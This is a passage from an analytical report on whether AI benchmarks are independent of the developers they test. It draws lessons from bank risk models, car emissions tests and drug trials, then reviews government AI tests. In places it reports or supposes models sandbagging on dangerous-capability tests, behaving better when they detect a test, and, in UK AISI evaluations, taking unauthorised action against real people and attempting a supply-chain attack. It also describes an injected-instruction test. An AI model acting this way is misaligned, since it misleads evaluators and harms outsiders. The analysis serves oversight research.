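A rising gap suggests that developers are training for the public test, but commercial competition alone could cause the rise. The researchers would therefore also track the gap on a similar benchmark that no government had adopted. If the average gap rose from 3 points before adoption to 9 afterward on the adopted test, and from 3 to 7 on the other, the estimated effect of adoption would be (9 − 3) − (7 − 3) = 2 points. On a dangerous-capability test, a public score below the held-out score would suggest sandbagging, but this check would not detect a model that sandbagged on both sets of questions.

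Governments tend to adopt popular tests, which developers may already be training for, so the two benchmarks being compared should show similar score trends before the adoption date. Developers also differ in how much they care about a particular government. If adoption by an American agency widened the gap between scores on the two benchmarks, the gap should grow more for companies that sell to federal agencies than for those that don't.

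The comparison would need about 200 models before adoption and 200 after it to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point effect, if gaps typically vary by 5 points from model to model and are independent between the two tests. Under the same assumptions, about 22 before and 22 after would be enough for a 6-point effect.

FrontierScience is a possible subject, because CAISI began publishing scores on it in May 2026 and OpenAI has held back most of the questions. An outside group would have to run the models and treat OpenAI's own scores with caution, because the company has seen every question. But CAISI attaches no reward or penalty to the scores, so any effect is probably small. The first benchmark that a government makes a condition of a contract would be a better subject, if someone writes the held-out questions before developers learn of the requirement.

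## What happened in other industries where regulated firms supplied the measure?

No government has yet tied enough money to an AI benchmark to show how companies would respond. Banks, carmakers and drug companies have decades of experience with official scores that affect their finances. In all three industries, researchers later compared the official figures with independent evidence.

| Case | Who wrote the measure | Who ran it | Who could check it against reality |
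|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Each bank, with a supervisor's approval | The bank | Supervisors and central banks, from records of which borrowers defaulted |
| Car emissions | Public authorities, later with carmakers' help | The carmaker | Researchers, from drivers' fuel records, and since 2021 officials, from meters in the cars |
| Drug trials | Usually the company that sells the drug | The company, or researchers it pays | Regulators, from the trial data, and other researchers, from trials of their own |

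### Bank capital

Bank capital rules are the closest match because the banks built the measure themselves. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses first. Until 2007, German banks needed the same capital for nearly every unsecured company loan, however risky. Basel II, an international agreement, then let them set the amount with their own models.

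A bank's model predicts the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a fixed formula turns that prediction into a capital requirement. For every €100 of unsecured lending, the bank needs about €5.19 of capital at a predicted risk of 0.38% and €6.09 at 0.54%. Banks prefer to hold less capital, so they gain from low predictions. Supervisors had to approve each model, and could do so only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years.

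In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared predictions with actual defaults at the 45 German banks that adopted the new method. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under the new rules and others waiting. The bank reported predictions for both, but only those for approved loans affected its capital. The table covers 2008 to 2012 and counts each loan once a year.

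| Loans at the 45 banks | Records | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets the capital requirement | 237,985 | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Prediction has no effect on capital yet | 59,000 | 2.62% | 2.17% |

Poor modelling doesn't explain this difference, because the approved models were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. The two groups of borrowers could still have differed, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms with one loan of each kind from different banks. Both banks were predicting the same event, since a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all of a firm's loans. For the same firm in the same year, the predictions that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't.

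Banks underestimated risk most where doing so reduced their required capital the most. Under the formula, a small cut in predicted risk lowers required capital much more for a safe loan than for a risky one. For the quarter of loans they rated safest, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. For the quarter they rated riskiest, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the prediction. Sorting loans by prediction exaggerates this difference, because some loans land in the safest group through honest underestimates. But if honest mistakes were the only cause, the predictions for the riskiest group would have been too high, and they were also too low.

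By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €80.3 billion of capital against the unsecured part of these loans if they had predicted defaults correctly. The rules required only €45.6 billion.

Banks don't seem to have lowered their predictions on old loans, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. The underestimates were worse on loans granted in the year after the reform than on those from the year before. Bank staff may have left out bad news that doesn't appear in a firm's accounts, such as doubts about its managers.

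The estimates could also be too low without any bank being dishonest. Suppose three banks honestly put a firm's risk at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the truth is 2%. The bank that says 1% offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the supervisor sees only the most optimistic estimate. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but the loans under the new rules carried an average interest rate of about 8.8%, compared with 7.9% for the others, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The researchers had to infer these rates, and could do so for only a small share of the loans. They do not accuse the banks of fraud.

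Regulators have since agreed on higher minimums for predicted risk and a limit on how much capital a bank can save by using its own model. The European Central Bank also began more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models. More recent figures look much better. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) found in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* that European banks' predicted default rates for small and medium-sized businesses averaged 1.5 times the actual rate.

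Some predictions were still too low, despite that average. They affected about 3% of the lending under realistic assumptions, and 16.7% under a simpler test that ignores the tendency of firms to fail at the same time. The German study covered different loans in worse years, so the new rules may not explain all of the improvement. But comparing predictions with outcomes is now routine, because banks have to report predicted and actual default rates for each grade of borrower.

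### Car emissions

Europe's old car test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), went wrong even though public authorities had written it. Each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. DieselNet traces the official use of the NEDC's almost identical predecessor to a European directive. Carmakers determine the official carbon dioxide (CO2) figures in laboratory tests, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024).

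The NEDC gave carmakers several legal ways to lower a car's official CO2 figure. Before the test, the car had to stand for at least six hours at 20°C to 30°C. A laboratory could choose the warm end of that range, where the engine oil is thinner and the car burns less fuel after a cold start. It could also start the test with a fully charged battery, which reduced the load on the engine. The carmaker could then declare a CO2 figure below the measured one, as long as the measurement was no more than 4% above the declared figure. A car measured at 125 grams per kilometre could therefore have an official figure of just over 120.

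In *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, compared official figures with fuel use on the road for about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. Real emissions exceeded official ones by about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017. Official emissions fell by 30% over that period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. With the gaps added back, emissions on the road fell by only 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams.

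The NEDC hardly changed during those years, so its unrealistic speeds can explain the gap but not why it kept growing. The stakes rose in 2009, when the EU set binding CO2 limits with fines. Official emissions, which had been falling by about 1% a year, then began to fall by about 3% a year. The gap had already started to widen faster after 2007.

The gap also jumped when carmakers redesigned a model, which suggests that engineering mattered more than drivers' habits. Some of that engineering was useful. A system that turns the engine off at a standstill saves fuel, but it saves more in a test with many stops than on a motorway.

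Volkswagen, by contrast, broke the law. Software in its diesel cars detected the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The scandal broke in 2015 and mainly concerned nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, whereas the ICCT's figures concern fuel use and CO2. An AI model that detects a test and behaves better during it would distort a score in much the same way, even if its developer did not intend this.

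Europe began replacing the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) in 2017. A United Nations working party developed the new test's speed pattern from records of real driving, according to *Development of the World-wide harmonized Light duty Test Cycle (WLTC)*. Carmakers sat on the working groups alongside regulators, as the test-equipment maker HORIBA describes, but the new test was still far more realistic. Among cars logged on Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record their fuel use, the gap between official and recorded consumption fell from about 37% for cars registered in 2016 to about 8% for those registered in 2018.

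Officials also gained ways to check the results. Testers now measure air pollutants by driving cars on the road with portable equipment. National authorities must verify official CO2 figures by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission. New cars have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021. The United States had relied on independent tests of cars in use for many years, and Tietge told CleanTechnica (2017) that it was no surprise the gap had grown much less there.

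The meters show that the problem has shrunk for ordinary cars but not for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) covers almost eight million cars. The gap for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, rose from 18% for those registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. These figures are higher than Spritmonitor's partly because the website has few company cars. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test assumes that people drive on the battery far more than they do.

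By 2024, the ratio of plug-in hybrids' actual emissions to their official ratings had risen to six, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. Carmakers want the EU to cancel a correction planned for 2027.

The carmakers' association ACEA has argued that laboratory tests exist mainly to help customers compare cars, and that real fuel use depends on traffic, weather and driving style (reported in e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). The tests would allow a fair comparison if they were wrong by the same proportion for every car, but they understate emissions from plug-in hybrids by much more than average. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 had an average official figure of 28 grams and emitted 138. A petrol car with an official figure of 110 grams and the average gap would emit about 131. A customer comparing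 the official figures would think the plug-in hybrid emitted about a quarter as much as the petrol car, when it actually emitted slightly more.

### Drug trials

A drug company usually chooses the patients, the comparison treatment and the outcome its trial will measure. It also pays for the trial and sends the results to a regulator, which can examine the data but rarely runs a trial of its own.

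In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues examined 75 papers on whether sponsorship affects results (*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*). Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The review found no apparent difference in how studies reported harms.

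Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Researchers can assign patients at random and count every result honestly, yet still favour the sponsor by comparing the new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including framing the question and choosing which results to publish. Companies may also pay mostly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias.

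Governments and medical journals responded by requiring companies to register trials publicly before they start. Registration makes it harder for a company to hide a failed trial or quietly switch to an outcome that looks better. In the United States, a company can also ask the Food and Drug Administration to agree to a trial's design and main outcome in advance, which gives the regulator a say in what counts as success.

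AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* points out that registration still leaves room for bias in the design, the choice of patients and the analysis. It summarises an earlier version of the Cochrane review, in which sponsored studies were 24% more likely to report that the product worked. The later figure of 27% shows no improvement, but many of the trials in both versions took place before registration became compulsory.

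*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers newer trials. Of the 409 with company funding, 359 had published their full protocol, the detailed plan for the trial. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 90% of those and 84% of the other 50, a difference that could easily be chance. Favourable results were no less common among trials with published protocols. However, these trials were all highly cited, and trials are often highly cited because the drug worked. A published protocol mainly helps outsiders notice when a company departs from it.

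### Where the comparison with AI fails

The main difference from other industries is that many AI scores have no agreed real-world outcome to check them against. A loan default has a date and a legal definition, and a car burns a measurable amount of fuel. Nobody has a comparable record of whether a model is "harmless", and even the doctors who judged HealthBench answers disagreed in more than a fifth of cases.

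Drug trials resemble AI benchmarks more closely when they measure a stand-in for health, such as cholesterol. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that 189 of 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, reported only stand-ins. But other trials had already shown that people who take statins have fewer heart attacks. For most AI benchmarks, no such research links higher scores to better results for the people who use the model.

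Even when everyone agrees on the outcome to measure, predictions of rare events take a lot of data to check. Among 100 of the loans that German banks rated safest, the banks' predictions implied 0.06 defaults and the true rate implied 0.53, so the most likely number was zero either way. Behn and colleagues could see the error only because they had tens of thousands of such loans. A catastrophe caused by an AI model should be much rarer than a default, and officials want to prevent the first one rather than wait for data.

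Safeguards also make it hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was right. If a model does well on a test of hacking ability and its developer adds strong safeguards, there may be no attacks, whether or not the test was right. Developers also replace their models within months, so by the time anyone has collected enough data, most customers may be using a newer model.

AI developers also have different incentives. The German banks gained whenever they predicted a lower risk, but an AI developer may want a high score on one test and a low score on another. A developer's benchmark also measures its rivals, whereas a bank's model rated only that bank's borrowers. The developer can gain by making rivals look worse, but this gives them a reason to look for faults in the benchmark. The size of the errors in banking or car testing is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with AI.

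Researchers could check some AI scores against real outcomes, such as whether software projects accept a model's repairs or whether patients who use a medical chatbot get the right treatment sooner. They have no such outcome for a test of whether a model would escape its developer's control, unless a model actually escapes.

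## Do tests built by governments avoid the problem?

A government that builds its own test decides what to measure and can keep the tasks secret from the companies it tests. This removes the developer's influence over the questions, but government tests have had setup errors, and some became too easy for AI models within months. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Developers are not required to take part in any of the American or British tests in the table below.

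| Test | Who writes the tasks | Are the tasks public? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | CAISI | No | A short description and scores |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | CAISI chose them from a university's platform | Yes | The tasks and scores |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Data providers, under a scheme open to anyone | No | Test plans and scoring rules |
| UK AISI's simulated networks | UK AISI, with advice from Britain's cyber security agency on the newer ones | No | Descriptions and results |
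| White House benchmark for hacking ability | Federal agencies | No, classified | Neither the tasks nor the threshold |
| China's safety benchmark | A state institute, with companies and experts | Still in development in July 2026 | The subjects it will cover |

### What CAISI has built

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line tool, a program that people run by typing commands, in another programming language. For example, the model might get a Python program that counts the words in a file and have to rewrite it in Rust. CAISI then runs hidden test cases on the new version and records the share it passes. The original program defines the correct behaviour, so PortBench should avoid much of SWE-bench Verified's trouble with unfair tests.

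Outsiders know little more about it than that. In May, CAISI said it planned to release an in-depth description, but its July assessment of GLM-5.2 gave only two sentences and did not name the tools or say how many tasks there are. CAISI also says it reports the "maximum" percentage of test cases passed, without explaining what the maximum is taken over. If it means the best of several attempts, the scores are higher than a user would get from a single try.

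The published margins of error do put a limit on the number of tasks. Scores vary most from task to task when every task earns either 0% or 100%. For DeepSeek V4's average of 43.8%, that would be a standard deviation of 49.6 points. CAISI gives a standard error of 5.4 points, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, n. So

n ≤ (49.6 ÷ 5.4)² ≈ 84

If DeepSeek V4 attempted every task, PortBench has at most about 84 tasks, and probably fewer, because partial marks reduce the variation in scores. That is enough to show that GPT-5.5 is far ahead of DeepSeek V4, but too few to tell whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at 80.1%, is really better than GPT-5.5, at 78.0%.

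Outsiders also can't check CAISI's claim that PortBench is uncontaminated. If the tools are well-known public programs, models may have seen versions of them in several languages during training, even though nobody has published the benchmark. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled, but it reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it had to send the tasks outside those servers. A contract can forbid a company to keep the tasks or train on them, but the American developers have still had more opportunity to see them than DeepSeek has.

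CTF-Archive-Diamond has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. CAISI took them from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. Anyone can inspect the challenges, but developers can also train on them. CAISI made its three mathematics tests similarly, from student contests, so four of its five capability tests reuse problems that other people wrote.

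For GLM-5.2, CAISI also used three private tests of security and safeguards. In HijackEval, a model works in a simulated office where malicious instructions are hidden in its emails, calendar and documents. Another test consists of 30 requests for help with hacking, so a single answer changes the score by more than three points. The third uses sensitive questions about biology and records whether the model complies and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. A model that confidently gives useless instructions could look as dangerous as one that gives working ones. A developer's test could have the same flaw, but outsiders can't read the answers to CAISI's test to see how often it matters. Still, CAISI has a good reason to withhold the questions, since some might help a criminal.

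### NIST's evaluation on unseen data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation separates the people who supply the tasks from the body that runs them. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs and scores them.

NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the size and scoring rule of each of the first three tests and links to a test plan. One has 641 trials involving quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons. Another uses 10,000 trials to test whether models can help check variants in human genome data, and the third uses 3,000 to test whether they recognise public safety events in images. An outsider can therefore criticise the method without seeing the data.

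The program has produced little evidence about AI models so far. It started with results from one model, which the overview identifies only as "Example Model 1". NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's performance on these few tasks may not carry over to new ones. Anyone choosing a chatbot, or worried about a model's ability to hack, will learn almost nothing from the first three tests.

NIST's publication rules are better than those of most leaderboards. NIST says it will post results for every submitted system and name the organisation that submitted it. That rule would have stopped Meta from hiding its weaker versions of Llama 4. NIST also plans to publish the uncertainty of each score.

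The division of work has one gap, because participation is open to all and the road map doesn't stop a company from supplying both data and a model. Such a company could know the answers to its own test. NIST could deal with this by publishing each data provider's name and leaving that provider's models out of the ranking for its test.

### Britain's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI explained that shorter hacking challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across several computers. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

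Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. That version was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. By July, four publicly released models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

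In July, UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with the same range and with ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon's set of Chrome flaws.

| Model | Average step reached in The Last Ones (out of 32) | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | Significantly higher |

The two tests ranked the models in the same order, although a government built one and academics the other. That makes it less likely that either developer's choices produced the result. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run its own code, the most serious result, with any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so with an average of 20.

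UK AISI and CAISI had only a week to test Kimi K3 after its release, and the way Moonshot AI hosted the model restricted which tests they could run. In their joint report, the two government bodies based Kimi K3's overall hacking rating, the report's headline result, on ExploitBench alone, which is a university's test. They gave the rating a wider margin of error than other models' ratings.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The two governments concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. They avoided claiming more because the range has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its builders put there on purpose.

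### Zero Energy

UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber security agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its builders planted no route in, so a model has to find one they did not intend. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had.

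GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error in the test gave the model a head start. UK AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Those were deliberate choices that a reader can allow for. The error is harder to allow for, because only new runs without it would show how much it helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the head start alone can't explain the newer models' success.

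UK AISI itself disclosed the error, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding it because the range is private. A developer that discovered a similar error in its own secret test might have had a commercial reason not to disclose it.

Experts spent five months building Zero Energy, and the two models solved it the first time UK AISI tested them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). UK AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). A model with a true success rate of 90% would still complete all 12 runs about 28% of the time, so success rates on the range can barely distinguish the best models. UK AISI could still compare them by time and cost, and could use the range to test weaker models.

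ExploitBench became outdated about as quickly, so neither a government nor a university kept its test ahead of the models. Mythos Preview had the highest score in CAISI's July assessment, 57.2%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% for the new model. OpenAI may have used a different harness than CAISI did, but no later model can beat that score.

Building dangerous tests also creates risks. UK AISI said that in one routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). By October it had tightened the security of its testing systems and said more work remained.

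### The White House's secret framework

The White House's benchmark for hacking ability could matter more to developers than any test above, because it determines which models the government asks to see before release. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the June 2 order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop it. Both the benchmark and the threshold are secret, though officials may share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

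The framework is a separate document that sets out how companies and the government work together. The White House said it had finished it by the August 1 deadline but would not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes what the order required it to contain:

- a way for a developer to find out whether a model is covered
- rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property while the government has access to a model
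- the "trusted partners" that get a model early.

The public doesn't know how the final text deals with any of these.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed it on August 4 with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. No published record shows what the companies asked for or whether officials changed anything as a result. There is also no published record of a company writing tasks for the classified benchmark.

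The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order's text contradicts this by ruling out mandatory licensing. But Forlini reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market until the company improved their security. After that, a developer might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

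*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents. In an October 30 letter, it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

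The government did have to describe what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

| Withheld records | Pages | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential advice within government |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
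| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

Companies also contributed to the last group, since officials drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the government. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

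Protecting the test from gaming would not justify withholding the framework. Protect Democracy's narrowed request covers the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms of a related program, but no test questions. The order also didn't classify the framework. The case for withholding customer lists is stronger, but the government could black out company names and still publish the rules.

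The secrecy also favours large companies. In August, the public and much of the industry still did not know the threshold, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), though three of the largest developers had commented on a draft of the rules. Even a secret test needs an independent check. As far as the public record shows, the White House has kept outside experts away while including leading developers, whose models are tested, in the discussions.

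The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed, warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

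### China's benchmark has company co-authors

A government can also lead a benchmark and invite companies to help write it. China's industry ministry is doing this through its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. On July 13, 2026, the centre published a notice recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark with it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

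The benchmark will cover 31 risks, with tests of content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with automated attacks on models. The institute wants it to support companies' compliance, so the benchmark might eventually carry more force than the British and American tests.

Chen does not name any of the companies involved. Applications were due the day after the notice appeared, which left little time for anyone who had not heard about it in advance. If Chinese developers are among the co-authors, they will help define safety for their own models and their rivals', as they would in an industry consortium. The ministry's leading role does not remove this conflict of interest, but the ministry could reduce it by publishing who wrote each part.

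### Can a test be both secret and open to checking?

Publishing the method and a sample of tasks would let outsiders find many faults without exposing the whole test. Suppose a government had kept all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems secret except for 20 chosen at random. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the 500, so the chance that the sample would include at least one is

1 − 0.836²⁰ ≈ 97%

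The sample would be much less useful for estimating how common the faults were. With three faulty problems in 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to more than a third. Reviewers could show that the test needed a proper audit, but they could not tell how far to trust its scores.

The sample also has to be random, because an agency that picked its own examples would probably choose good ones. CAISI could first publish a digital fingerprint of every task, a code that hides the content but would no longer match if someone changed the task. A public lottery could then decide which tasks to release. The fingerprints would also be a public record of the tasks CAISI had committed to before it saw any results.

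Publishing a sample lets developers train on imitations of it, which is a bigger problem for a small test. If CAISI released 20 of PortBench's tasks, it would give away about a quarter or more of the benchmark. It would do better to write and publish 20 extra tasks of the same kind, though readers would then have to trust that these resembled those in the benchmark.

Some tasks, such as CAISI's biology questions, are too dangerous to publish even as a sample, but reviewers with security clearance could inspect them in private. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money. The British and American institutes, which already work together, could also audit each other's tests. Neither arrangement would let the public see the evidence, but more than one organisation would have looked for mistakes.

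A government could also publish a test after retiring it. Outsiders could then recheck old results, and developers would gain little by training on the tasks. This suits PortBench better than Zero Energy, which UK AISI may want to keep for testing weaker models. It used The Last Ones this way, testing Kimi K3 on it after stronger models had solved it.

For some subjects, new tasks can replace secret ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, compared with 100% on the original. The newer flaws may be harder, but the model is also less likely to have seen their solutions in training. Outsiders could check each task as soon as it was safe to publish.

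This works where new problems keep appearing, as with software flaws and mathematics contests. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, because one edition may be harder than the last. CAISI's statistical method could put several editions on one scale if enough models were tested on more than one.

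## What would make a benchmark independent of the developers it tests?

A benchmark is independent if none of the companies it tests controls the questions, the marking or the decision to repair or retire it. Outsiders could check this against seven requirements:

1. The authors and funders are public.
2. The owner keeps a record of everyone who has seen the tasks.
3. The grader does not come from a tested company.
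4. The author picks the tasks, and the evaluator picks the tests, before either knows the results.
5. A named person or body maintains the benchmark.
6. A rule set in advance decides when to retire it.
7. Anyone can report a fault and get an answer.

FrontierScience, SWE-bench Verified, ExploitBench and PortBench all fail at least one of these, and their authors include OpenAI, university researchers and CAISI itself.

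### Authors, funders and access

Disclosing who wrote and funded each benchmark would take little work and would prevent a repeat of the secrecy over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. UK AISI could add "author" and "funder" fields to its public catalogue. At half an hour per entry, filling them in for the 129 tests from Inspect Evals would take about 65 hours. A third field for the owner's shareholders would also help, because the first two would not show Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI.

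A record of access would list who could read the tasks or the answers, and when. It would help guard against a sponsor's engineers tuning a model for the kinds of problems they know will be on the test. The record only works for a held-out test, because nobody can list everyone who has read a public web page.

Limiting who can see the test questions is harder when a model runs on its developer's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy from developers, partly to protect held-out tests, just as developers need privacy from evaluators. The evaluator could run the model on its own servers, but the developer may refuse to hand over the weights. It is easier to get the developer to sign a contract not to keep the questions, but the contract won't reveal a breach.

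### Marking and selection

Grading with a program or an answer key is safest, but grading medical advice or office work takes judgement. An AI grader from a tested company can shift scores, as GPT-5 did on HealthBench, and human experts are expensive.

An evaluator could have an AI model mark every answer and experts re-mark a random sample. Suppose the AI grader gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong, and experts re-mark 200 answers from each of two companies. The margin of error on the difference in the grader's bias between the companies would be about 9 points. That is enough to detect a 20-point difference, but the check could easily miss a five-point one.

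Choosing tasks before seeing any model's results prevents an author from shaping a test around those results. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that five chosen models all got wrong. This puts those five models at an unfair disadvantage against any new one. Reuel and colleagues found a similar principle in bioinformatics, where researchers should not use the methods they are evaluating to create the reference answers. An author can still filter out easy questions using old models that it doesn't plan to rank, and without any filtering the test will saturate sooner.

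An evaluator's choice of benchmarks matters as much as an author's choice of tasks. With almost no extra work, CAISI could post a dated list of tests before it runs a model. It would then have to report its results on every test on the list or explain why it dropped one.

### Repairs, retirement and complaints

After OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, nobody took responsibility for removing its unfair tests. A named maintainer would have that job. But maintenance needs money every year, which is hard to raise, as Arcadia Impact found with Inspect Evals.

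A rule for when to retire a benchmark would stop developers from quietly dropping a test because their own models had fallen behind, and governments from keeping one out of habit. For example, CAISI could promise to retire any benchmark once an audit finds serious faults in 10% of its tasks. Under that rule, it would have retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after OpenAI's audit. Scores on a new test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one, so CAISI would need to run both for a while.

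A complaints procedure needs a public log, a deadline for answers and someone other than the benchmark's author to settle disputes. It also needs protection against selective complaints, because a developer has most reason to study the tasks its own model fails. Suppose two models each solve 400 of 500 tasks. The first model's developer correctly reports that 40 of the tasks it failed are faulty, ten of which the second model solved. If the maintainer removes all 40, the first model scores 400 out of 460 (87.0%) and the second 390 (84.8%), which turns a tie into a two-point lead. The maintainer could avoid this by also checking the tasks that the first model passed.

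### What BetterBench already covers

Reuel and colleagues turned some of these ideas into a scoring system in 2024. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and combined the answers with published advice into 46 criteria. At least two members of the team scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 for every criterion. The criteria include a contact person, a channel for feedback, and protection against contamination, such as encrypting the tasks.

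The system measures quality more than independence. The published overview of its criteria doesn't mention funding or whether a benchmark's author sells models, and Reuel and her colleagues left out retirement because they could not assess it for benchmarks still in use. Averaging can also hide a serious gap. Reuel and her colleagues treat a mean of 10 as reasonably good, but a benchmark that scored 15 for working code, 15 for a named contact and 0 for a feedback channel would average 10.

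*BetterBench* leaves payment, the choice of tasks and custody to each benchmark's author. Its main defence against capture is that anyone can read the scores online and dispute them. Developers still had an indirect influence, because the researchers prioritised common benchmarks, including ones that developers had recently reported results on.

### Four benchmarks against the seven requirements

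The table describes the situation in early December 2026. "Unclear" marks points that the author or CAISI might be able to settle by publishing a record.

| Requirement | FrontierScience | SWE-bench Verified | ExploitBench | PortBench |
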